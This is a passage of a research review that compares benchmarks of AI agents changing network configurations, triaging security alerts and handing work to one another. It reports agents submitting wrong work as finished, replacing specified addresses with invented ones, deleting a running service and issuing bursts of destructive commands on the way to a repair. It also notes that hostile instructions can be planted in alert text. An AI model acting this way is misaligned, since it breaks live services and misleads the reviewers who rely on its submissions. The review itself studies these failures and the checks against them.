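| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 46.0% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 15.4% | 37.3% | 0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 50.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 67.5% | 7.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 73.1% | 3.3% | 0% | 23.5% |
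| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 69.2% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

The pass rate ranges from 4.6% to 85.2% across settings. The best setting's average test score, 0.961, is much higher than its pass rate because the score gives partial credit when a run passes only some of a task's tests. An agent that meets three of four goals scores 0.75 but does not pass. The two figures imply that the best setting's failed runs still passed about 74% of their tests on average. The pass rate is the better measure for a company, since a network that meets most of a ticket's requirements may still leave someone without a connection.

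Converted to run counts, the best setting's results were 351 correct submissions, 16 wrong ones, and 113 runs that ran out of turns. In 58 of those 113 runs, the agent had met every goal but had not yet submitted, so the pass rate is higher than the share of runs that ended in a correct submission. In the other 55, the network was wrong.

The 16 wrong submissions matter most to a reviewer. A run that ends without a submission is easy to spot, and a company can hand it to an engineer or roll it back. A wrong submission looks just like a correct one to the reviewer. About 4% of the agent's submissions were wrong, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only 16 cases, and more thorough tests might have found more errors. The problem is far worse among the weaker settings. About half of the work that Qwen3-32B submitted with thinking on was wrong.

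The agent applies its commands as it goes, so on a live network the 55 runs that exhausted their turns would have left half-finished changes behind.

Thinking mode helped the other three models but lowered V4-Pro's pass rate by more than 11 points. Liu and colleagues found that V4-Pro sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, which the interface rejects, and then immediately submitted without having configured anything. Part of the decline therefore comes from a mismatch between the model and the test software, and a company could prevent it with a program that rejects empty submissions.

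Even tasks from the same template often ended differently when the addresses and other details changed. Across the eight settings, these differences account for a median of 57% of the variation in scores, though some of that may come from randomness in the models. A company that sees an agent complete one change therefore learns little about how it will handle the next change of the same kind.

### Four kinds of failure

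Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four types. The most familiar is a lack of knowledge. One agent had to combine several routes into a single summary in RIP, an old and simple routing protocol. It used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command. As a result, the summary never appeared, and the workaround disrupted other settings that the task required.

Other agents check the network repeatedly and do nothing with what they learn. One agent that had to set up connections between neighbouring networks kept requesting the same status reports and never completed all the connections. The DeepSeek models also checked often, spending more than half of their actions on it, not counting submissions and reading configurations, but they went on to fix the problems they found.

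Some agents give up early. In one run, the agent's first turn was malformed, and on its second it submitted without attempting any configuration. Runs under the other settings earned full marks on the same task.

The most worrying failures occur when agents replace details they were given. One task asked for a virtual private network over links whose addresses began with 192.168. The agent made up its own addresses, beginning with 10, and built an internally consistent configuration around them. The configuration failed the tests because they looked for the specified addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent fell back on patterns familiar from its training data.

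A simple program can detect an agent that repeats itself or submits nothing. Invented addresses are harder for a person to notice because the configuration is still coherent. On a live network, though, firewall rules and monitoring tools may still refer to the old addresses. A program can catch this better than a careful reader by comparing every address in the proposed change with the ticket and the existing configuration, and rejecting a change that overwrites an existing address without permission. Liu and colleagues propose a check of this kind before any command runs.

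### Damage on the way to a repair

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests agents on three kinds of task. In capacity planning, the agent writes Python code to query or extend a model of a data centre with 5,493 components. In routing repair, it fixes one or two faults on a router that connects a few small subnets. In the third task, it repairs the network policies of an online shop made up of 11 services. NetArena checks whether the agent reaches the right final state (correctness) and whether any step along the way breaks a constraint (safety). It also records how long the agent takes.

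NetArena generates new queries automatically, so it can test agents on thousands of them. Five agents built on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were correct on an average of 24% of the queries, and the best stayed below 60%. On sets of fewer than 200 queries, the average was 38%. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 queries and about 2 with 2,000, so two agents that seem equal on a small set may differ clearly on a large one. In the shop task, for instance, one GPT-4o agent looked about as safe as a Qwen agent on 150 queries but noticeably less safe on 2,000.

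An agent can also reach the right final state by unsafe means. Zhou and colleagues describe one that deleted a running part of the shop, which interrupted the service. The GPT-4o agents tended to act too boldly in that test, while other agents often did nothing even when a safe repair existed.

The shop task is the closest of these tests to a firewall change, because it checks both that allowed connections work and that forbidden ones fail. If a repair lets the shop's front end reach a service that the policy forbids, the test reports a mismatch. However, the agent receives an updated list of all mismatches after every command. A company would have to produce that list itself from a complete statement of which connections it wants.

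Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, repeated the routing task with ten newer models whose weights anyone can download. The models were credited with repairing between 18% and 77% of the networks, but in 12–15% of the cases the injected fault had not broken any connection, so the network already worked. Without those cases, the lowest rate falls to 7% and the highest to 73%.

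Labarta and colleagues also measured the harm done by single commands, using a program that counted the broken elements in the network before and after each one. Commands from weaker models increased the count more often. The same command could help in one state of the network and do damage in another, so a list of forbidden commands is not enough. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict a command's effect before it runs. Classifiers that used signals from inside the model had 28–38% fewer false negatives than one that used only externally visible information. They are promising as an additional check, but they require access to the model's internal workings, which customers of closed models normally lack.

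Results from different benchmarks can seem to contradict each other. In *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), GPT-5 succeeded in only 24% of 75 runs, although it had up to 100 turns. In 38.7% of its runs, it showed at least one sign of what the paper calls a meltdown, such as three destructive commands within five steps. NetAgentBench also applies the finished commands a second time to check whether the network still works, because automation tools often repeat commands. It has only five tasks, and its interface and rules differ from NetConfArena's, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 24% and 85.2% is due to the models. In *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents*, Du (2026) notes that incompatible task formats and measures make results hard to compare, and proposes a common format.

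### Adding an agent that verifies

One response to such errors is to have a second agent look for them. Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration*, built a system of this kind for mobile networks. Generator agents write a base station's configuration in segments, using similar example files. Verifier agents check each segment for missing, impossible or contradictory values and send back only the faulty ones. A deployment agent then writes the start-up commands, which a person must approve before they run.

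The test used ten requests, each specifying five settings such as the radio band and the network's country code. Each design produced 100 configurations per request, and a simulator tried to start a base station with each one. A configuration succeeded if it matched the request and the station started without errors. The complete design succeeded in 94.4% of cases, which Sarıdaş and colleagues report as a 22.7% gain over writing the whole file in one pass. Dividing the work into segments brought a gain of 15.4% on its own, and adding a verifier to the one-pass version brought 8.2%. The segmented version took 80 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for one-pass writing and verification.

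Verification helped with some requests much more than others. On the hardest, it raised success from 39% to 89% for the one-pass version and from 47% to 88% for the segmented one. Sarıdaş and colleagues attribute the initial failures to conflicts between the instructions, the retrieved examples and what the model had learned in training.

The loop is meant to continue until the verifier finds nothing wrong, so if it ran as designed, the verifier had approved the configurations behind the remaining 5.6% of failures. Before verification, most errors were syntax errors or duplicated settings, but almost all of those that remained afterward were invalid values. The generator and verifier both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, the only model tested. The task was also easier than most network changes in one respect, because each run created a new base station and there was no existing service to break.

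*Multi-Agent LLM System for Cisco Router Configuration* (Rozsíval, Matoušek and Kotala, Brno University of Technology, 2025) describes a system that relies less on a model's judgement. Its agents divide a request into small steps and write the commands for each. To validate the configuration, an agent chooses from a catalogue of hand-written functions, some of which use Batfish, and fills in the details to check. Ordinary code then decides whether the configuration passes. The system also looks for changes that none of the chosen functions covers, reports them to the user as unverified and suggests how to check them. Finally, it proposes tests for the deployed network.

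Checking changes with code is more dependable than asking a second model to judge them, but the agent can still choose an irrelevant function or fill in the wrong address, and the search for gaps also depends on a model. The list of unverified changes is still useful because a reviewer can use it to decide where to look. Rozsíval and colleagues describe a prototype and give no accuracy figures, so they have not shown that the design works better than a verifier agent.

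### Side effects, larger networks and newer models

None of NetConfArena's 16 groups of tasks is about firewall rules. Most concern routing between networks or the labelled paths that large carriers use. The tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass while leaking routes or breaking connections elsewhere. If Red Hat's port request were a NetConfArena task, the rule that admits the client's whole segment could pass. The 85.2% therefore measures how often the requested change worked, and the share that worked without unwanted effects is probably lower. Liu and colleagues plan to add network verification to the tests, which would catch more of these effects.

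*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for side effects. Its emulated network already carries about ten kinds of service, each with thousands of rules or settings, and a program checks whether these are intact after the agent's work. Using a raw command line, the agent failed in all six runs. The same model succeeded at the same task in all six runs, at about a tenth of the cost, when it used an interface that accepts only structured service requests, validates each change and rolls it back if necessary. Six pairs of runs are few, but a result this one-sided would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The interface a company gives its agent may therefore matter as much as the model it buys.

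The agents damaged no existing services through any of the interfaces. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which isolates customers from one another, rather than to the agents' care. The number of runs also limits the conclusion, because even if 20 runs pass without damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 15%, which no operator would accept. The structured interface in this study includes rollback, but NetConfArena leaves it out, so its results don't show whether an agent can safely undo its own half-finished work.

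Another gap is that all of NetConfArena's networks are small; the run described above involved four routers. *RoutingBench* (2026) covers data centres of up to 50,000 routers, but it tests only whether agents can analyse routing changes, not make them. GPT-5.4 reached its limit at 50,000 routers. The benchmark defines this limit as the point where a quarter of the tasks exceed the model's input capacity or take more than an hour.

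Large networks also tend to mix equipment from different manufacturers, and the same instruction can mean different things on different equipment. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a path that may use only links with certain labels. If an engineer lists two labels, a Juniper router accepts a link that has either, while a Cisco router requires both. An agent that translates the setting line by line would therefore change which links the traffic can take. NetConfArena does not cover networks with equipment from several manufacturers.

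None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Even *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026), from October, uses GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium 3. *ITBench-AA*, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, gives some idea of where NetConfArena's best model stood in the spring. Its agents diagnose faults in cloud systems, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, the leader, 46% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models would therefore probably pass more of NetConfArena's tasks too, but diagnosis is a different skill, and a higher pass rate would not show how many of the remaining failures the agent submits as finished. NetConfArena is open source, so a company can measure that itself. It would need to run the model it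 plans to use and add tests for connections that must stay closed.

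## Tests of agents that triage security alerts

Researchers can test a network change by running the network, but they can grade a triage decision only if they know whether the alert came from an attack. Companies seldom know this for alerts they dismissed, so several tests use recorded or staged attacks, where the researchers know what the attacker did and when.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

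*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) turns one such recording into a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. Over four days, an attacker searches a web server for hidden directories, looks for weaknesses in its WordPress software, scans other services and gains administrator rights. The researchers replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs and raises alerts, and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 225 match the attacker's recorded actions, and the other 1,022 count as benign.

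Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The agent starts with a single alert. It can search the surrounding logs for related alerts, a user name or address, or unusual patterns, and it decides what to look for and when to stop. It then dismisses or escalates the alert. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

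| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
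| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach did best. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

These rates are per alert, and one attack can raise many alerts. Probing the web server produced 220, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 133. An analyst who received a few of those would have learned of the probing, so a false-negative rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of attacks would go unnoticed. A missed alert matters much more when a step in the attack raises only one or two, as happened when the attacker gained administrator rights.

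### How the agents came to dismiss attacks

The researchers also analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of their searches returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in that case, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. If an agent searches for a web address that the attacker requested once, it will find only the alert it started from, even if the attacker requested hundreds of other addresses in the same minute.

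Together, the five approaches made 1,148 dismissals after their searches found no records. In about 18% of these, the alert was an attack, the same share as in the whole sample, so these dismissals were no safer than dismissing alerts at random. When the searches had found something, about 9% of dismissed alerts were attacks. The researchers did not vary the search results experimentally, so part of the difference may arise because some attack alerts are harder to investigate.

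Self-review made the decisions less accurate. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both check a decision in the same conversation that produced it, so the model sees its earlier reasoning. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

The two reviews did harm in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65, yet the agent caught six fewer attack alerts than before the review. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals and almost as many dismissals into escalations, and the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new record since its first decision.

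The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although dismissal is the riskier decision. In four of the five approaches, fewer of the searches before a dismissal found anything. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### An investigator, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these three faults. It divides the investigation among four components:

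1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs each search and writes the result to a ledger. The system can add entries to the ledger but never overwrites one. An empty result and a failed search get different entries.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed decision and cites its evidence. Once it has used its five searches, it has to commit on the basis of what it has.
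4. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing information that could change it.
5. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or names the evidence it still needs and starts another round, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Searches that find nothing are not enough on their own.

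In one case, the Strategist proposed, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that seven logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary objected that all seven had succeeded and had come from one internal address, which is how a mail program behaves when it reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 benign ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Most of the additional alerts it escalated were real attacks. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, roughly seven times what Direct-Prompt cost.

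The two reviewing agents contributed less to the low miss rate than one might expect. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 proposals, all of which would have escalated benign alerts. This cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not prevent any missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never asked for a second round, the part of the design meant to repair incomplete searches.

A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, points the same way.

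| Version | Attack alerts dismissed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist working alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system, which used 5.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments providers count to measure a model's work). Only the version without the Judge did worse than the full system by a margin too large to put down to chance.

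Most of AIDA's improvement therefore probably comes from whatever distinguishes the Strategist from the five earlier approaches. A likely cause is its instructions, which tell it to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and not to read an empty search as a sign that an alert is benign. They also say that, for scans, the alert's own text may be the only evidence of an attack. However, an attacker can also plant hostile instructions in that text. A company could easily give the same instructions to a single agent, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test the instructions separately.

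### Two rules that find almost every attack

AIDA's score looks less impressive next to a list of the rules that raised the alerts.

| Wazuh rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned a 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
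| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A 400 error means that a web server could not process a request. A filter that escalated every alert from the first two rules and dismissed the rest would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 2.2%, and raise no false alarms. It would also beat AIDA on the F1 score, a common summary measure equal to 2*C*/(2*C* + *E*), where *C* is the number of attacks caught and *E* is the total number of missed attacks and false alarms. The filter would score 440/445, or 0.989, compared with AIDA's 0.958.

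This filter is unsuitable for defending a company, because choosing its two rules requires knowing the answers in advance, and on most web servers broken links and faulty software also cause 400 errors. But its score shows that the benchmark hardly ever tested the main difficulty of triage, which is telling an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule.

The alerts for encrypted connections are an exception. Three came from attacks, apparently the service scans, and 273 were benign. AIDA dismissed all three attack alerts. Each one's log line is identical to that of a benign event except for the time and process number, so the text could not have shown which alerts came from attacks. Outside the web probing, AIDA caught one attack alert out of five.

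Simple methods also did well in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eight language models, without search tools, on 178 alerts from a laboratory network and compared them with small classifiers that learn from the words in labelled alerts. A linear classifier had the best F1 score. GPT-4.1 missed 29.8% of the attacks and flagged 29.7% of the benign alerts. The comparison favours the classifiers, because they had learned from alerts from the same laboratory while the language models had seen no examples. But a company with a few years of labelled tickets has the same advantage, so it should find out how well a simple classifier works before it pays for an agent.

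AIDA had another advantage over the approaches it beat, because Tsegai and colleagues designed it after studying how those approaches failed on the same 1,247 alerts they then tested it on. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts, but these came from the same four days as the test alerts.

A second scenario is a fairer test, because Tsegai and colleagues ran it without changing the instructions. It has 337 alerts, 20 of them from attacks. AIDA missed one attack alert and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%. The researchers also report no results for the other approaches or for a simple filter in this scenario. In the missed case, the Strategist searched for a web path that the attacker had requested only once. It found nothing else, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed with its mistake.

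The result also depends heavily on the model. On the 300-alert set, AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. It missed 39% of attack alerts with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 91% with Llama 3.1 8B. A company that changes the model behind its triage agent should therefore repeat its tests.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Attacks made up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample. Real security teams may process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Suppose that 10 alerts in 10,000 come from attacks and that AIDA makes errors at the same rates as in the benchmark:

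- Attack alerts escalated: 10 × 218/225 ≈ 9.7
- Benign alerts escalated: 9,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 117
- Share of escalations that are real attacks: 9.7/(9.7 + 117) ≈ 7.6%

| | AIDA, benchmark | AIDA, 10 in 10,000 | Direct-Prompt, benchmark | Direct-Prompt, 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts caught | 218 of 225 | 9.7 of 10 | 134 of 225 | 6.0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 12 | 117 | 1 | 10 |
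| Share of alerts escalated | 18.4% | 1.3% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of escalations that are real | 95% | 8% | 99% | 38% |

Analysts would receive a much smaller share of the alerts than in the benchmark, but only about one in 13 escalated alerts would be a real attack. Compared with Direct-Prompt, AIDA would catch about four more attack alerts and raise about 107 more false alarms. For most companies, the extra detections probably justify the extra false alarms, though this depends on how long an analyst needs for each false alarm.

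The figure of 117 is uncertain because it rests on 12 errors, and the data are compatible with anything from about 70 to 200. Three rules produced 96% of the benign alerts in the benchmark. Harmless activity is more varied in a real company, so the figure could be higher still there.

The calculation also shows why a vendor's accuracy figure can mislead. If 10 alerts in 10,000 are attacks, an agent that dismisses every alert is right 99.9% of the time.

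### Staged investigations in other studies

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) compares a single prompt with a staged workflow. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and the other when there was no attack. They started each investigation with an invented alert that read "Suspicious behaviour".

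With the single prompt, the model saw the alert and a summary of the network-monitoring logs, and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. In the workflow, the model was first called to choose from a menu of database queries and pick keywords to search for in other logs. Ordinary code ran the searches. In a second call, the model summarised the results, and in a third it gave the verdict or requested one more round. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs. The table gives the number of malicious, uncertain and benign verdicts, in that order.

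| Model | Attack, single prompt | Attack, workflow | No attack, single prompt | No attack, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 86 / 14 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 48 / 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 37 / 63 | 1 / 14 / 85 |

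The single prompt never identified the attack, while the workflow identified it in 93% of runs. The paper's text describes the single prompt's failures as benign verdicts, but most were "uncertain". If a company escalates uncertain cases, as it should, the single prompt would have dismissed the attack in 34% of runs and the workflow in about 2%. GPT-5-mini would not have saved analysts any investigations with either method, because it never labeled the harmless logs benign.

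Running a model 100 times on the same logs shows how consistent it is, but Eilertsen and colleagues tested only one attack and one quiet period. The attack was also conspicuous, with 286 failed logins to one account, and the workflow's instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for. The single prompt had no access to the login records, so the study shows that a model needs to see the relevant evidence. It does not show that dividing the work into stages helps, which would require comparing the workflow with one agent that could run the same searches.

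Newer models judge alerts well when someone else has selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models the recorded network traffic behind each alert. On a set of 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, GPT-5 missed two attacks and escalated no false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed no attacks and escalated four false alarms. On a second set, each of the four models tested missed one of the five attacks, but with so few attacks the true miss rate could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

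These scores are far better than those of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, where the agents had to find the evidence themselves. Finding the evidence may be the harder part of the job, but the models with the better scores were also newer. In longer investigations, with several questions about each incident, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in 8 of 25 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 5.

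*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compares a system that divides the work among several agents with a single agent that has the same tools. It uses several thousand real investigations from companies' security operations centres, in which analysts had recorded their steps and final decisions. In the divided system, one agent manages the process and another matches the alert to one or more workflows, such as a new user account or logins from places too far apart for the time between them. Other agents gather evidence for each workflow, and a final agent decides. The system escalates the alert if any workflow calls for it. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, which sells security software.

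| System | F1, alerts that needed action | F1, other alerts | False-positive rate | Needed action but dismissed (calculated) | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 0.61 | 0.73 | 29.8% | about 35% | 28 |
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 0.77 | 24.9% | about 31% | 45 |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 0.86 | 14.2% | about 22% | 152 |

Wei and colleagues do not report how many of the alerts that needed action each system dismissed, but the other three measures imply it if they describe the same test set. For every 100 harmless alerts, CORTEX wrongly escalated 14.2 and correctly dismissed 85.8. An F1 score of 0.86 on harmless alerts implies 27.9 errors in total, counting wrong escalations and wrong dismissals, so 13.7 must be wrong dismissals. The F1 score on alerts that needed action then implies 49.5 correct escalations. CORTEX therefore dismissed 13.7 of 63.2 alerts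 that needed action, or about 22%. The same calculation puts the share of alerts that needed action at about 39% for all three systems, as expected if they were tested on the same alerts.

CORTEX improved on the single agent, but it probably still dismissed more than a fifth of the alerts it should have escalated. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work. The workflow instructions contain fixed policies that a short script could apply, such as escalating unusual file access when its risk score exceeds 1,000. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the single agents received the same thresholds.

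Some of these policies could make CORTEX miss attacks. One workflow escalates malicious code in PowerShell, a common tool for running commands on Windows, only if the user is an administrator. If the same code ran on an ordinary employee's computer, CORTEX would dismiss the alert unless another workflow flagged it. Reviewing the evidence further would not help, because the agents would be following their instructions correctly.

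### Errors that a second check shares

Whether a second check catches the first one's mistakes depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. ALERT-BENCH allows a rough test. If the five approaches had made their errors independently, one could multiply their miss rates to estimate how many attack alerts all five would dismiss:

225 × 0.404 × 0.516 × 0.542 × 0.511 × 0.702 ≈ 9

In fact, all five dismissed 26. By the same reasoning, all five should have caught about 4 attack alerts, but they caught 32. The errors cluster on the same alerts. One reason is that some alerts are harder than others, and 20 of the 26 came from the WordPress scan. Another may be that all five approaches used the same model, but the experiment can't separate the two reasons because it didn't run the approaches with a different model.

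If a company ran all five of the model's checks and escalated an alert whenever any of them would, it would catch more attacks than with a single check but still miss 26 of the 225 attack alerts, or 11.6%. If the checks' errors were independent, it would miss only 4%. It would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 benign alerts. At 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, that means about 1,400 false alarms to catch roughly nine attack alerts.

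AIDA, however, escalated 23 of the 26 shared misses using the same model, so most of them could be caught with GPT-4.1. A company that finds its agent and its reviewer making the same mistakes should therefore check their instructions and searches as well as the model.

Starting a new conversation for the review does not by itself make it independent. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a new conversation and without knowing which model had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. When the models instead answered the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the original error or a compatible one 79% of the time. The study tested fairly small models on medical images rather than logs, but AIDA's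 miss in the second scenario is an example of the same problem.

A different model may review work better than the model that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than same-model review. The study is small, and the raw outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist.

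Different models share many errors too. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap is greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. In triage, a majority vote would also dismiss any attack that only a minority of the agents recognised.

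*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions to reasoning problems after being trained to do so. Nobody has yet shown the same for security alerts.

Giving the reviewer a narrower question also helps. Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances by having the model identify one visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from a rival, look for that detail without seeing either answer, and use the result to choose between them. A triage system could run a similar check before each dismissal. Ordinary code could search for all activity from the alert's source address in the surrounding hour, regardless of what the agent had searched for, and block the dismissal if it found requests to hundreds of different web addresses. In AIDA's second scenario, this search would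 probably have revealed the scan that all three agents missed.

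## Experiments on agents that rely on one another

AIDA's separate reviewer sees the same evidence as the agent it reviews. But when a company divides a workflow among specialised agents, each has its own tools and documents and knows only what the others tell it about the rest of the job. An agent may also act just because another agent asked it to. A handover can therefore go wrong because the information is false or incomplete, or because the request comes from someone with no right to make it.

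### A company of eleven agents

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first problem with EntCollabBench, a simulated company that keeps its agents strictly apart.

| Department | Agents | What they alone can use |
|---|---|---|
| IT | Service desk, change engineer | IT tickets |
| Human resources | HR specialist | HR cases |
| Customer service | Support specialist | Customer cases |
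| Shared services | Knowledge-base specialist, collaboration specialist | Knowledge articles (the first agent only) |
| Engineering | Developer, tester | Code repository |
| Approval centre | Finance, legal and procurement specialists | Policy and case documents, read-only |

The eight agents outside the approval centre also share email, calendar, chat and file storage. The server rejects any call to a system that lacks a valid token identifying the agent. To get something done in another department, an agent has to send a request and choose what background to give the recipient. The recipient has a separate memory and works from that message.

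In 200 of the 300 tasks, agents change records, for example by opening an incident, updating an article and inviting people to a meeting. In the other 100, the approval agents decide whether a request complies with policy, and they can approve it, reject it, or ask for missing documents or prior approval. The policies consist of 290 rules that a language model extracted from the software company GitLab's public handbook and from EU data-protection law. A fixed program computes the correct decision, and an agent passes only if it reaches that decision and cites the right rules. For the 200 record-changing tasks, three language models compare each agent's actions and the resulting database changes with a reference solution, and the majority decides. Their verdicts matched human judgement in 97 of 100 cases.

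The table gives the share of tasks that the five best models completed. In multi-stage tasks, later stages build on earlier ones.

| Model | All 300 tasks | Record changes, one stage (160) | Record changes, multi-stage (40) | Approvals, one stage (80) | Approvals, multi-stage (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
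| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3% | 40.6% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 30.0% |

Even the best approval agents got about one in five single-stage cases wrong. Some of those errors were wrong citations, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent approved something that the policy forbids. A company that wants an agent to approve or block requests would need that number.

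### Where the handovers failed

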